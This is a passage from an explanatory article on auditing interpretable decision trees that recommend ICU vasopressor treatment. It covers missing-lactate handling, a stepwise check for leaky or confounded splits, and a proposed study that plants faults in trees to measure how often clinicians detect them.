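The tree also learns the ward's testing habits. If it uses lactate only after finding low blood pressure, it relies on staff testing those patients, and at a hospital with different habits the value may be missing. The penalty on missing values doesn't apply to a "lactate measured?" column, which always has an answer, so the designer has to leave that column out. If the pipeline carries readings forward, the designer also has to decide when one is old enough to count as missing. When missing tests are informative, as they often are in hospital records, a tree that avoids missing values may predict less well than one that can use the missingness.

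Stempfle and colleagues also suggest future work on a tree that stops at the first missing value and gives the answer for the group it has reached. A treatment tree could instead stop there and show staff which test is missing.

### Checking one suspicious split

The order of these checks matters, because a leak can make every later result meaningless.

1. Rebuild the column from information available before the decision. If its values change, correct the column and regrow the tree.
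2. Count the real, old and filled-in values on each side of the split.
3. Change only this column for a set of test patients. Count how many recommendations change, and ask clinicians whether the direction makes sense.
4. Remove the column and regrow the tree several times on different samples of patients. Look for a replacement that carries the same information.
5. Score the starts and stops separately, and compare them with the copying rule. For advice about starting treatment, also score the tree on records from before treatment.
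6. Test the tree on records from a ward or hospital with different routines.

If the split fails at step 3 or later, the designer may still need the column to adjust for confounding.

### Measuring how often clinicians notice

These checks take time, and they would be less necessary if clinicians could reliably find the faults by reading the trees. Researchers could test whether they can by planting known artifacts in policy trees and asking intensive-care clinicians to review them.

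Simulated records would be the best starting point, because the researchers would know why each patient received treatment. Real records may already contain faults that nobody has found, so a clinician who objected to an apparently sound split might be right. In the simulation, vasopressors could depend only on blood pressure, lactate and how ill the patient looks. The researchers would then grow a sound tree and several faulty ones:

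- one from records with a "lactate measured?" column
- one from records in which the median replaces missing lactate values
- one from records in which total fluid includes the current window
- one that repeats the last vasopressor dose

Shuffling the planted column would confirm that each faulty tree really uses it. The researchers would randomly assign each clinician one tree, without saying whether it contained a fault, and ask which splits they would refuse to trust and why. Half the clinicians would also see how many values on each side of a split were real measurements. The main results would be

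detection rate = planted splits flagged / planted splits shown

false-alarm rate = sound splits flagged / sound splits shown

A test of whether readers can spot shortcuts needs both faulty and sound splits, because a reader who distrusts every split would find every fault. It also needs to record readers' reasons, since someone might flag the right split for an unrelated reason.

If the extra counts raised the detection rate from 40% to 60%, a study with one planted split per clinician would need about 95 clinicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding that many is realistic, since Sivaraman and colleagues recruited 228 critical-care physicians for their sepsis experiment. Comparing the four faults with one another would take more people, or several trees per person.

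The researchers could then run the automatic tests on the same trees and count how many faults only the clinicians found and how many only the tests found.
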